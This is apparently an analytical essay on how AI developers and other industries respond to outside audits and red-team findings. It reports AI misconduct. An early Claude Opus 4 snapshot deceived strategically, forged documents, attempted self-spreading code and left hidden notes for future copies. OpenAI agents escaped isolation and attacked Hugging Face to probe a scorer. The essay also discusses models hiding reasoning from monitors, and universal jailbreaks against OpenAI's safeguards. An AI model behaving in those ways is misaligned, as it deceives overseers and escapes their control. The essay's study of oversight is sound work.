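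This could mean that the doctors were undervaluing good research. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), Kesselheim and his co-authors worried about this and thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, took the same view in an editorial. The Incidental Economist replies that some of the worst problems don't show up in a summary. A company may have withheld data, left its failed trials unpublished or had someone else secretly write the paper. If these problems are more common in company-funded trials, it makes sense to trust those trials a little less, even when they look rigorous.

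Lundh and colleagues' review supports this reply, since the usual checks on methods did not explain the bias they found. But it doesn't obviously justify cutting trust by half. If bias caused the whole difference between company-funded and other studies, about a fifth of the favourable company results would be undeserved (27 of every 127). That fifth and the halving of trust don't measure the same thing, and a doctor who already has a reliable drug may sensibly refuse a new one over a modest doubt. Still, cutting trust equally for every trial is probably unfair to the best ones, because randomisation and blinding prevent at least some of the ways in which a sponsor could influence the outcome.

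The experiment can't show whether the doctors were right, because the trials were imaginary and had no true answer to compare with their judgements. It may also exaggerate how much doctors normally care about funding. As NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out, the participants knew that the trials weren't real and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures. They also read several summaries with different funders, which made the contrast hard to miss.

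Researchers hid the purpose of two later experiments from participants and found no clear discount for company funding. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) asked 354 French general practitioners to read one trial summary each and rate their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. The summaries described 75 real company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. Naming the company raised the average rating by 0.2 points, while naming it and also listing the trial researchers' financial ties lowered the average by 0.4. Both results could easily be due to chance. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a small discount. Some of the doctors may also have assumed that a company had paid even when the summary didn't mention it.

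Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found much the same among 395 Dutch psychiatrists, who read a summary of a study of an invented drug for psychosis. On a 10-point scale, they rated the credibility of the company-funded version at 4.64 and the other version at 4.76, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet when asked for their general views, the same psychiatrists agreed strongly that a drug company can influence a study's results, with an average score of 8 out of 10.

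The trial's result made more difference. The psychiatrists rated the trial at 5.10 when the new drug failed to beat the existing one, and at 4.29 when it succeeded. Perhaps they had learned that favorable drug results are often overstated. Those who had recently received money from a drug company rated the summary higher, but this is weak evidence because there were only 14 of them and the analysis was exploratory.

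Readers don't reliably discount paid findings. They seem to do so when someone draws attention to the funding, or when, like the Gujarat regulator, they have learned from experience that the reports are worthless. Disclosing the funding in a sentence at the bottom of a report may therefore do little to protect readers unless they stop to think about it.

The ideal experiment for AI would give people identical audit reports and vary only whether the developer or a neutral body arranged the audit, but none seems to have been published. Brundage and colleagues cite recent polling suggesting that Americans prefer independent experts to company self-assessment, and even to direct testing by the government. People interviewed about labels for AI systems in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of an unbiased outside authority best.

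Neither source covers the harder case of an outside expert whom the company has chosen. A person could prefer METR to OpenAI's own staff and still be unsure how to judge a METR report whose wording OpenAI had to approve. People may also say they want independent audits and then, like the psychiatrists, ignore who arranged the one they are reading. The reactions of OpenAI's engineers or a government's technical staff matter more here than the general public's, and they might be quite different.

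### Whether reputation keeps paid testers honest

Concern for their reputation might also keep paid testers honest, without changing who pays them. If a tester is caught hiding its clients' problems, people will stop believing its reports, and clients will have no reason to pay for them.

There is some evidence for this even in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues mention a companion study in which they found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Perhaps a few factories with little to hide wanted a report the regulator would believe. Duflo and colleagues also think reputation works better in a market with only a few testers, where each has more to lose.

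But this didn't prevent false reports in Gujarat, where auditors wrongly passed 29% of readings under the old rules. A tester can have a different reputation with the people who buy its reports than with the people who read them. An auditor known for leniency could attract more factories, and hardly anyone checked its readings before the experiment.

The American credit rating agencies are a harder case for the reputation argument. They are few and well known, so they should have had good reason to be careful, but the companies whose bonds they rate usually pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even a very concentrated market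 won't keep reports reliable without oversight by a regulator.

Reputation probably does most to keep testers honest when outsiders can catch a bad report. AI has an advantage over other fields in this respect, because thousands of people start attacking a popular chatbot on the day it is released. A tester who had reported that the model never helps with poisons would lose credibility if a user got it to do so within an hour. The threat to a tester's reputation is much weaker when the assessment covers a company's internal systems, which the public can't examine. It's also weaker for rare flaws, since even a careful tester will miss some of them and a careless one can blame bad luck.

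### What carries over to AI testing

Auditors in Gujarat knew exactly what to measure. The limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and an engineer with the same equipment could take another reading about ten days later. AI red-teamers usually look for flaws that nobody has described yet. If SecureBio reported no serious weakness and a second team then found one, SecureBio might have been biased, rushed, less skilled or unlucky. Repeating the search would be useful, but a conflicting result would be much weaker evidence of dishonesty than a conflicting pollution reading.

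This also makes the accuracy bonus hard to copy. The Gujarat scheme could pay for accuracy because it had a reasonably good measure of the truth. A fund that paid AI testers for each flaw would get many trivial ones. If it paid them for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have a reason to stick to the obvious attacks.

Some AI tests resemble pollution readings because a second team can check them, for example by recounting a model's refusals on a fixed set of dangerous prompts. Random checks of this kind would probably discourage false reporting in AI as well, if the developer kept the tested version available. They would not reveal flaws that the prompts didn't cover.

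The forensic experiment is more relevant to findings that depend on judgement. Judging whether a chatbot's instructions would help an amateur make a weapon is much more subjective than counting refusals, so allegiance can influence the answer more. But the allegiance need not be to the developer. A tester whose job is to break the model may see a clean report as a failure and exaggerate a minor problem. In court, each expert knew which outcome would help their side, but an AI tester's side is less obvious, especially if the developer sincerely wants to hear about problems before launch.

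The drug studies suggest that checklists are not enough, since a report can satisfy every item in the AEF-1 standard and still address the question that suited the developer. AI testing may be more exposed to this problem than medicine, because the developer often chooses the version of the model as well as the question. However, the reviewers compared whole drug studies, including the company's choice of which drug to test. No one has yet made a similar comparison for AI, so we can't say whether commissioned reports are more favourable than neutral ones, or by how much.

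The experiments on readers probably apply least well to AI testing. The doctors had a one-page summary and no way to check it. A developer can usually check a reported flaw on its own model, but a government official reading that the testers found nothing is in much the same position as the doctors. That official needs to know who arranged the test, and the French and Dutch results suggest that many readers won't take this into account unless prompted.

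## How developers respond to tests they agreed to

A developer knows far more about its own model than the doctors in those experiments knew about the drugs. It can try a reported attack itself, and if it agreed to the test, it usually had a say in what the testers examined. Developers should therefore take outside findings more seriously in these cases than in most others.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

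The fullest record of a developer's response concerns OpenAI's model gpt-oss. In 2025 OpenAI retrained the model to see how much harm a malicious user could do with it, and whether it would reach "High", a level of dangerous ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method. The company reports in the model card that it gave them a draft of the research paper, unpublished details of the training data and an hour to question the paper's authors.

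According to METR, OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it related to catastrophic risk, concerned the tests or ways of drawing out the model's capabilities, took no more than 14 business days, and required only obtainable data. A proposal for six months of trials with real laboratory novices, for example, would have been out of scope. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered mitigations. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

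METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a later model's ProtocolQA score could determine whether it counted as High. In response, OpenAI replaced a version of the test that had overestimated performance, added training on procedures with deliberate errors, and built a new test from 52 procedures that aren't available online. The retrained gpt-oss still scored below the expert benchmarks on both tests.

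OpenAI and METR count the adopted recommendations differently. METR writes that OpenAI indicated it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table lists eight: five of seven on getting better performance from the model, two of six on extra tests, one of three requests for information, and none on mitigations.

The most likely explanation is METR's urgent request for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI lists this request as implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed and gives no credit for it in the table. Counting it would bring the total to nine.

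Other numbers are inconsistent. OpenAI reports 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, 12 of them urgent. If METR made 17, six of them urgent, then the other two reviewers made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI must have merged some recommendations or labelled them differently, and it doesn't give a count for each reviewer. Totals like "nine of 17" are therefore an unreliable measure of acceptance, and the recommendations OpenAI refused are more informative.

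METR asked which scores would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High, and why. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

Publishing a threshold in advance lets outsiders see when a model crosses it. A company that keeps its threshold private can explain afterwards why a high score was not high enough, and nobody outside can tell whether it changed the threshold. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for using judgement, since tests have flaws (ProtocolQA had one) and a fixed score on a bad test could mislead everyone. But METR suggested a compromise in which the company would regularly update its thresholds and show them to outside reviewers before each round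 of testing, which would meet most of this objection.

OpenAI also declined three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it captures real laboratory work imperfectly. ProtocolQA was the only one of the four original biology tests on which o3 did worse than the experts, although o3 also did worse than them on the new test. OpenAI answered that ProtocolQA gave a unique safety signal and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. The other two were for additional measurements, from which OpenAI expected to learn little.

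OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which had seen METR's recommendations, concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability. METR and SecureBio each made limited outside checks, but neither repeated OpenAI's retraining. METR compared the published paper with its own list of urgent recommendations. SecureBio tested a retrained version and found it generally stronger than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 but weaker than o3.

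METR's post about the review needed OpenAI's approval. METR made one material edit, removing a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR writes that the edit did not change its conclusions, but the deleted reference concerned OpenAI's follow-up on the criteria, so readers lost some evidence about the issue on which OpenAI had conceded least.

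### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5

Developers accept a working attack on a public product much more easily. In July 2025, under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless, but then found a combination of methods that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

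OpenAI had little reason to contest the finding, since the attack could be repeated, the repair was evidently quick, and nobody disputes that a stranger shouldn't be able to control someone else's computer. However, OpenAI does not mention a retest by CAISI. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a notice from NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the details. It adds the government's endorsement to OpenAI's account but no new evidence that the repair worked.

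From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. When it found a way through, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI attacked them again to check the repairs. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for the next tests.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers or correcting how it enforced its policies. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards for almost any forbidden request, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, and a real attacker would probably have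 been banned before finishing.

UK AISI's later test of GPT-5.5 began in much the same way. Its experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against cyberattacks, Transformer reports. This was serious because UK AISI rated GPT-5.5 the best model in the world at individual cyber tasks. Anthropic had kept its comparable model, Mythos, from the general public, but OpenAI was offering a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and so depended heavily on the safeguards.

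OpenAI said its own red-teaming had confirmed a fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version. This matters because a company can block the specific attack described in a report while remaining vulnerable to a similar one. OpenAI's red-teamers may have looked for similar attacks, but OpenAI had arranged their work too. The company also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, which gives some protection even if a jailbreak still works.

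On both occasions, OpenAI accepted UK AISI's finding of a specific, repairable flaw, but UK AISI confirmed the repairs only in the 2025 case. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without waiting until a proper retest was possible.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic contracted Apollo Research to test an early, unfinished version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other advanced model Apollo had studied. In test scenarios, the model forged legal documents, tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the model deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

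Anthropic chose to publish this advice in its system card. It agreed that the snapshot behaved badly, since its staff had seen much the same thing, and called the increase in such behavior over an earlier Claude model "highly concerning". It partly disagreed about what the result meant, because most of Apollo's scenarios instructed the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and none gave it ordinary instructions that a business would use. The snapshot also had a known defect that made it obey harmful instructions far too readily.

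Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset containing harmful instructions of this kind. It didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several changes to its training to fix the problem. It reports that the final model very rarely behaved this way.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic followed Apollo's advice. It did not release the snapshot, but a company that gives testers an early version presumably expects to change it before launch, so Anthropic might have held the snapshot back anyway. In its reply, Anthropic did not address the advice against internal use. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, but judged from its own similar scenarios that the final version behaved roughly like other models already in use.

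In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one contributor called the decision not to bring Apollo back for the final model "a strange choice", but thought companies that don't admit such risks at all were far worse. The criticism seems fair. Apollo already had the tests, and a second run would have been much better evidence than Anthropic's prediction of the result.

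For a review it began in August 2025, METR had permission to talk to Apollo about the early snapshot. It also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model and the effect of the remedies. Anthropic shared some of the evidence in response, but by then people were already using the model.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

That review covered a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted drafts and answered its questions, partly in interviews with key employees. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low but found some of the reasoning overconfident.

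The main dispute was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with harmful aims would have to think about them in writing, where monitors could catch it. METR thought a model might learn in training to act on such aims almost by instinct, without writing anything down. A model might also recognise a test without writing that down, which would make Anthropic's tests of its behaviour less reassuring than they looked. METR considered all this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

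METR asked Anthropic whether training might have taught the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic accepted many of the criticisms, but also because METR withdrew some points after Anthropic explained itself.

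In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they largely agreed with METR and with Anthropic's internal reviewers, but did not endorse every concern and published without waiting for everyone to agree. They also write that the exercise supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. This is a bigger response than a one-day patch, but because two teams reviewed the report, it is unclear how much of the response was due to METR.

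METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist, but had completed only one interview by publication. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is limited evidence. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer models. The stakes were low because Anthropic wrote the report as practice for a future obligation, and no release depended on it.

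In 2026 METR reviewed two documents about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was already in public use. One was another sabotage report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) endorses the conclusion that the risk is very low but not negligible. However, METR said it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims from Anthropic's tests.

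METR settled some of its objections in private correspondence. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In one exchange, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors.

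METR (2026) added in its summary that its confidence was based partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That was sensible evidence to use in March, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model.

The second document was a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and so cause a catastrophe. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It told them the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it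 at 1 in 1,000.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but warned that people may feel pushed towards reassuring answers in a conversation. It also objected to the wording of the survey, which asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

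METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

METR then wrote a second version of its review, based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. This version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), omits the complaint about the missing answer, because METR expected a correction, but keeps the verdict that the evidence is inadequate. METR proposed a larger sample, finer answer options and neutral wording for future surveys.

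### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models is weaker evidence of whether developers accept outside findings. Each company ran its own safety tests on models its rival had already released, so no launch was at stake. Each also had a reason to be polite about the other's methods, since dismissing them as unfair would have invited the same response.

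It is difficult to show that the exercise caused any change. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.1 by the time it published its sabotage report. If either new model did better on a weakness that the other company had pointed out, its developer might already have been working on that weakness. The exercise shows that competitors can agree to publish unflattering results about each other, but there is no good evidence that those results changed anything.

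### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI also chose the outsiders who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR supplied two of the three investigators and, as usual, took no payment, which it could afford to do. According to CNBC (2026), METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Because another company had suffered the attack, OpenAI could hardly deny it and would have had to tighten its security even without METR's investigation. Whatever OpenAI did next therefore can't be attributed entirely to the investigators' findings.

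The METR and Redwood pilot on monitoring came closest to an outside check of the repairs, but it covered only part of OpenAI's defences, and the reviewers did not verify the company's patches.

OpenAI later gave METR a larger role as an embedded assessor. But after it dismissed the three safety researchers in the autumn, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If he is right, OpenAI may have made the next investigation harder, even though it accepted this one.

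### Which findings developers accept

Developers seem readier to fix a demonstrated flaw than to run another test that might reveal one. OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day and strengthened its safeguards in response to UK AISI's jailbreaks, and METR expected Anthropic to correct a miscounted survey answer. But OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six proposals for extra tests of gpt-oss, although all six had to be feasible within 14 business days. These cases give less support to the expectation that developers resist findings that challenge a threshold or a release date.

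OpenAI kept its threshold criteria for gpt-oss private after METR had asked twice, and it declined to reconsider ProtocolQA's role in them during the release. After criticizing Anthropic's survey, METR expected Anthropic to describe the results more accurately, but not to run a new survey for that report.

Resistance is only one possible explanation. Another is that arguments about thresholds are harder to settle than arguments about jailbreaks. A tester can show a jailbreak working, but two competent researchers may disagree for months about how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. Some challenges to a threshold will also be mistaken. In the survey case, METR agreed that the risk was very low, so Anthropic had no urgent reason to redo the work.

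The best counterexample is Anthropic's discovery about its training. METR's question cast doubt on a central argument of the sabotage report, and Anthropic investigated, admitted that its first answer might be wrong and rewrote part of its case. The admission was easier because the model was already public and the report was only a practice run. Still, the finding was neither narrow nor easy to fix, and a company that only wanted a favourable review could have stuck to its first answer.

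We have almost no evidence on whether developers would delay a release because of an outside tester's findings. Anthropic did not deploy the version that Apollo had warned against, but we don't know that it ever intended to. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 without a proper retest by UK AISI, which suggests that a developer might not wait. None of these testers examined a finished model just before launch and publicly told the company to wait, so we can only guess how a developer would respond.

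### The cases the public can see

The public mostly learns about agreed tests when the developer permits it, and developers probably prefer to disclose tests that make them look good. A company would much rather publicize a flaw that its engineers fixed by the next day than a serious danger that an outsider reported and it ignored. Cases where companies ignore such reports could therefore be common without appearing in the published record.

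If developers accepted 50 of 100 findings but let testers publish 40 of the accepted ones and only 10 of the rejected ones, readers would see an acceptance rate of 80% rather than 50%. Several of the real accounts also come from the developers themselves. OpenAI described the ChatGPT Agent repair in a post about the benefits of working with governments, and much of what is public about Apollo's warning comes from Anthropic's system card.

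Developers have varying control over what testers write. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on gpt-oss. Anthropic looked over METR's 2025 review before publication and made no changes. For the review of its section on automated research, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which it did not use. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This is a useful safeguard, because people would have known to ask why if the review had never appeared.

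METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review. The terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) were already better, because the companies had no right to approve it.

Published cases can also overrepresent disputes, because journalists like them and frustrated testers may go public, as Apollo's head of research did when he complained about access to OpenAI. But a tester who does this risks losing access to the next model, so public complaints probably offset only a small part of what developers keep private. The published cases are good evidence that developers sometimes act on outside findings, but they don't show how often.

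| Case | Who arranged it | Main finding | Developer's response | Outside check of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | OpenAI | Weaknesses in its tests; unclear criteria for "High" | Changed several tests; kept its thresholds private | METR compared the published paper with its urgent recommendations |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI and CAISI | Two security vulnerabilities | Fixed within one business day | No retest mentioned |
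| Biological safeguards, 2025 | OpenAI and UK AISI | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses | Repeated repairs | Yes, UK AISI tested in rounds |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | OpenAI and UK AISI | Universal jailbreak after six hours | Says it fixed the problem; launched the model | UK AISI could not verify the final version |
| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic | Frequent deception; advice against deployment | Agreed in part; changed the training | No results from Apollo's tests on the final model |
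| Sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Anthropic | Risk low, but some arguments overconfident | Revised the report; changed training practices; left some disagreements open | METR reviewed the revised report |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, 2026 | Anthropic | Risk very low, but some claims weakly supported | Supplied more evidence; METR expected revisions | METR reviewed a second version |
| Opus 4.6 and automated research, 2026 | Anthropic | Evidence inadequate, though METR agreed that the risk was very low | METR expected a correction of the survey count | METR reviewed the expected changes |
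| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other, 2025 | Both companies | Each tested the other's released models | Results published; no change clearly traceable | None known |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | OpenAI | How its agents escaped and attacked | Accepted that the attack happened; later gave METR a larger role | Partial, through the monitoring pilot |

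## How developers respond to tests they did not ask for

A tester who never asked the developer's permission has no contract with it, so the developer can't limit what is tested or block the report. But the developer has made no commitments and can ignore the results. The best-documented example comes from tests of face analysis systems several years before chatbots became popular.

### Gender Shades

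In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. The researchers used the programs as any customer could, on photographs of members of parliament that included far more women and dark-skinned people than the usual test sets. All three programs did worst on women with darker skin. IBM's classified only 65.3% of them correctly, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

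Buolamwini and Gebru followed the computer security custom of telling the vendor about a flaw before telling the public. They sent all three companies the paper in December 2017 with the company names left out, and published it with the names in February 2018.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and from Kairos, a small Miami company, neither of which had been in the first study. The gap in the table is the difference between a program's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

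| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. The researchers had not given anyone their set of photographs, so the companies couldn't have trained on it directly, although the original paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild it.

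Amazon and Kairos, which FedScoop described as "a kind of control group", are a poor one. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as fast as the companies named in the first study. Raji and Buolamwini also picked Kairos partly because it had already engaged publicly with that study, so the study may have influenced it. IBM, which the first study named, still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women, not far below Kairos's 22.5%.

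The better evidence that the audit caused the changes is that all three companies' systems improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the study had highlighted, and hardly at all on lighter-skinned men, for whom they already made few errors. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

IBM accepted the finding and repaired its program. It then reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17%. IBM had counted only the answers for which its program gave a confidence score above 99%.

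Amazon disputed the finding, saying that Raji and Buolamwini had tested gender classification, whereas police use a separate function that matches one face to another. It also said that they had used an old version of its product. Amazon said it advised police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence, and that its own tests had found no false matches at that level. Buolamwini answered that bias in one of a company's face products is a reason to doubt the others.

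Amazon was right that matching faces and classifying gender are different tasks, and Raji and Buolamwini later warned against assuming that progress on one carries over to the other. But that difference also means Amazon's tests of matching could not refute a result about gender. Amazon's complaint about the old version shows at most that it might have fixed the flaw by then.

Amazon did change the product. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that both Amazon and Microsoft released updates after the audits, and that each company's gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task outsiders had publicly tested. Amazon therefore reached the third level of acceptance, changing something, while still arguing about the second. The smaller gaps on the audited task also suggest that companies may repair only what a public audit measures, so a customer who used Amazon's software for another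 task could have gained little from the update.

Other companies have accepted such findings more openly. Twitter used a program to crop the pictures in people's timelines, and outside researchers found that it favoured white faces. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Twitter's own team confirmed the bias, and the company acknowledged it and stopped using the program for most pictures. Automatic cropping was easy to give up, though, because Twitter could show the whole picture instead.

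### NIST's face recognition tests

In December 2019 the standards agency NIST published a much larger study of 189 face recognition programs, covering most of the industry. NIST measured matching, the task Amazon had said was the relevant one. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. The rate of false matches was often highest for African-American women.

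Developers submit programs to NIST voluntarily, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers can't see. Amazon had not submitted a program. A weakness of voluntary submission is that a company that expects a bad result can stay away. Gender Shades did not have this weakness because it tested programs as a customer, and a company can't easily keep customers out.

Both supporters and critics of the technology could use NIST's measurements, so neither side needed to attack them. Vendors could advertise a good ranking, and other supporters stressed that the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences between groups. Critics in Congress cited the large gaps as a reason to restrict the technology. Lawmakers had also used Gender Shades, which Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited in letters to the FBI and two other federal agencies.

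The comparison between Gender Shades and NIST's study is too rough to show that companies fight hostile tests and accept neutral ones. The two tested different tasks, and NIST's study came out after two years of publicity about biased face software, when the problem had become harder to deny. Companies had also volunteered for NIST's test, so the ones most likely to object were missing. Nobody followed up on NIST's study, as Raji and Buolamwini did on Gender Shades, to measure how much each company had improved because of it. Gender Shades was also uninvited rather than hostile in the way a competitor's test would be, since Buolamwini and Gebru had no rival product to sell.

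In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least for a time. The companies made these decisions during nationwide protests against police racism, so the tests were probably only part of the reason.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

A tester with an obvious stake in the result is easier to find today. In September 2025 CAISI, which had just helped OpenAI to secure ChatGPT Agent by agreement, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that DeepSeek had not requested. It compared three of them with four American models on 19 sets of tests, some public and some private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

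- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work, for example by sending phishing emails.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
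- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the evaluation compared "American vs. adversary AI" and showed that American AI "dominates". But MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes his own experts warning that the methods had known limitations and that including a model did not "assert [its] superiority over any other model".

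Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. He makes AI models with the refusals removed, so he has an interest in how people see open models that are easy to jailbreak. Some of his objections are weak. He complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, but one of the four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download. He is right that CAISI found no spyware in DeepSeek's models, but NIST didn't claim otherwise in its announcement.

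Two of his points are better. CAISI looked for Chinese government narratives but not for American ones, so its result can't show which country's models are more biased overall. It also used private tests that outsiders can't repeat, so readers have to trust a tester whose boss had just declared victory.

CAISI's later evaluations partly address the charge, though CAISI was not replying to Hartford. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

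CAISI and DeepSeek still disagreed about how capable V4 Pro was. By DeepSeek's figures, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private programming test that CAISI had built, they scored 44% and 60%. Perhaps DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public tests, or perhaps CAISI's private test suited American models. V4 Pro also trailed, by 46% to 63%, on a reasoning test held by an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation, which supports the first explanation.

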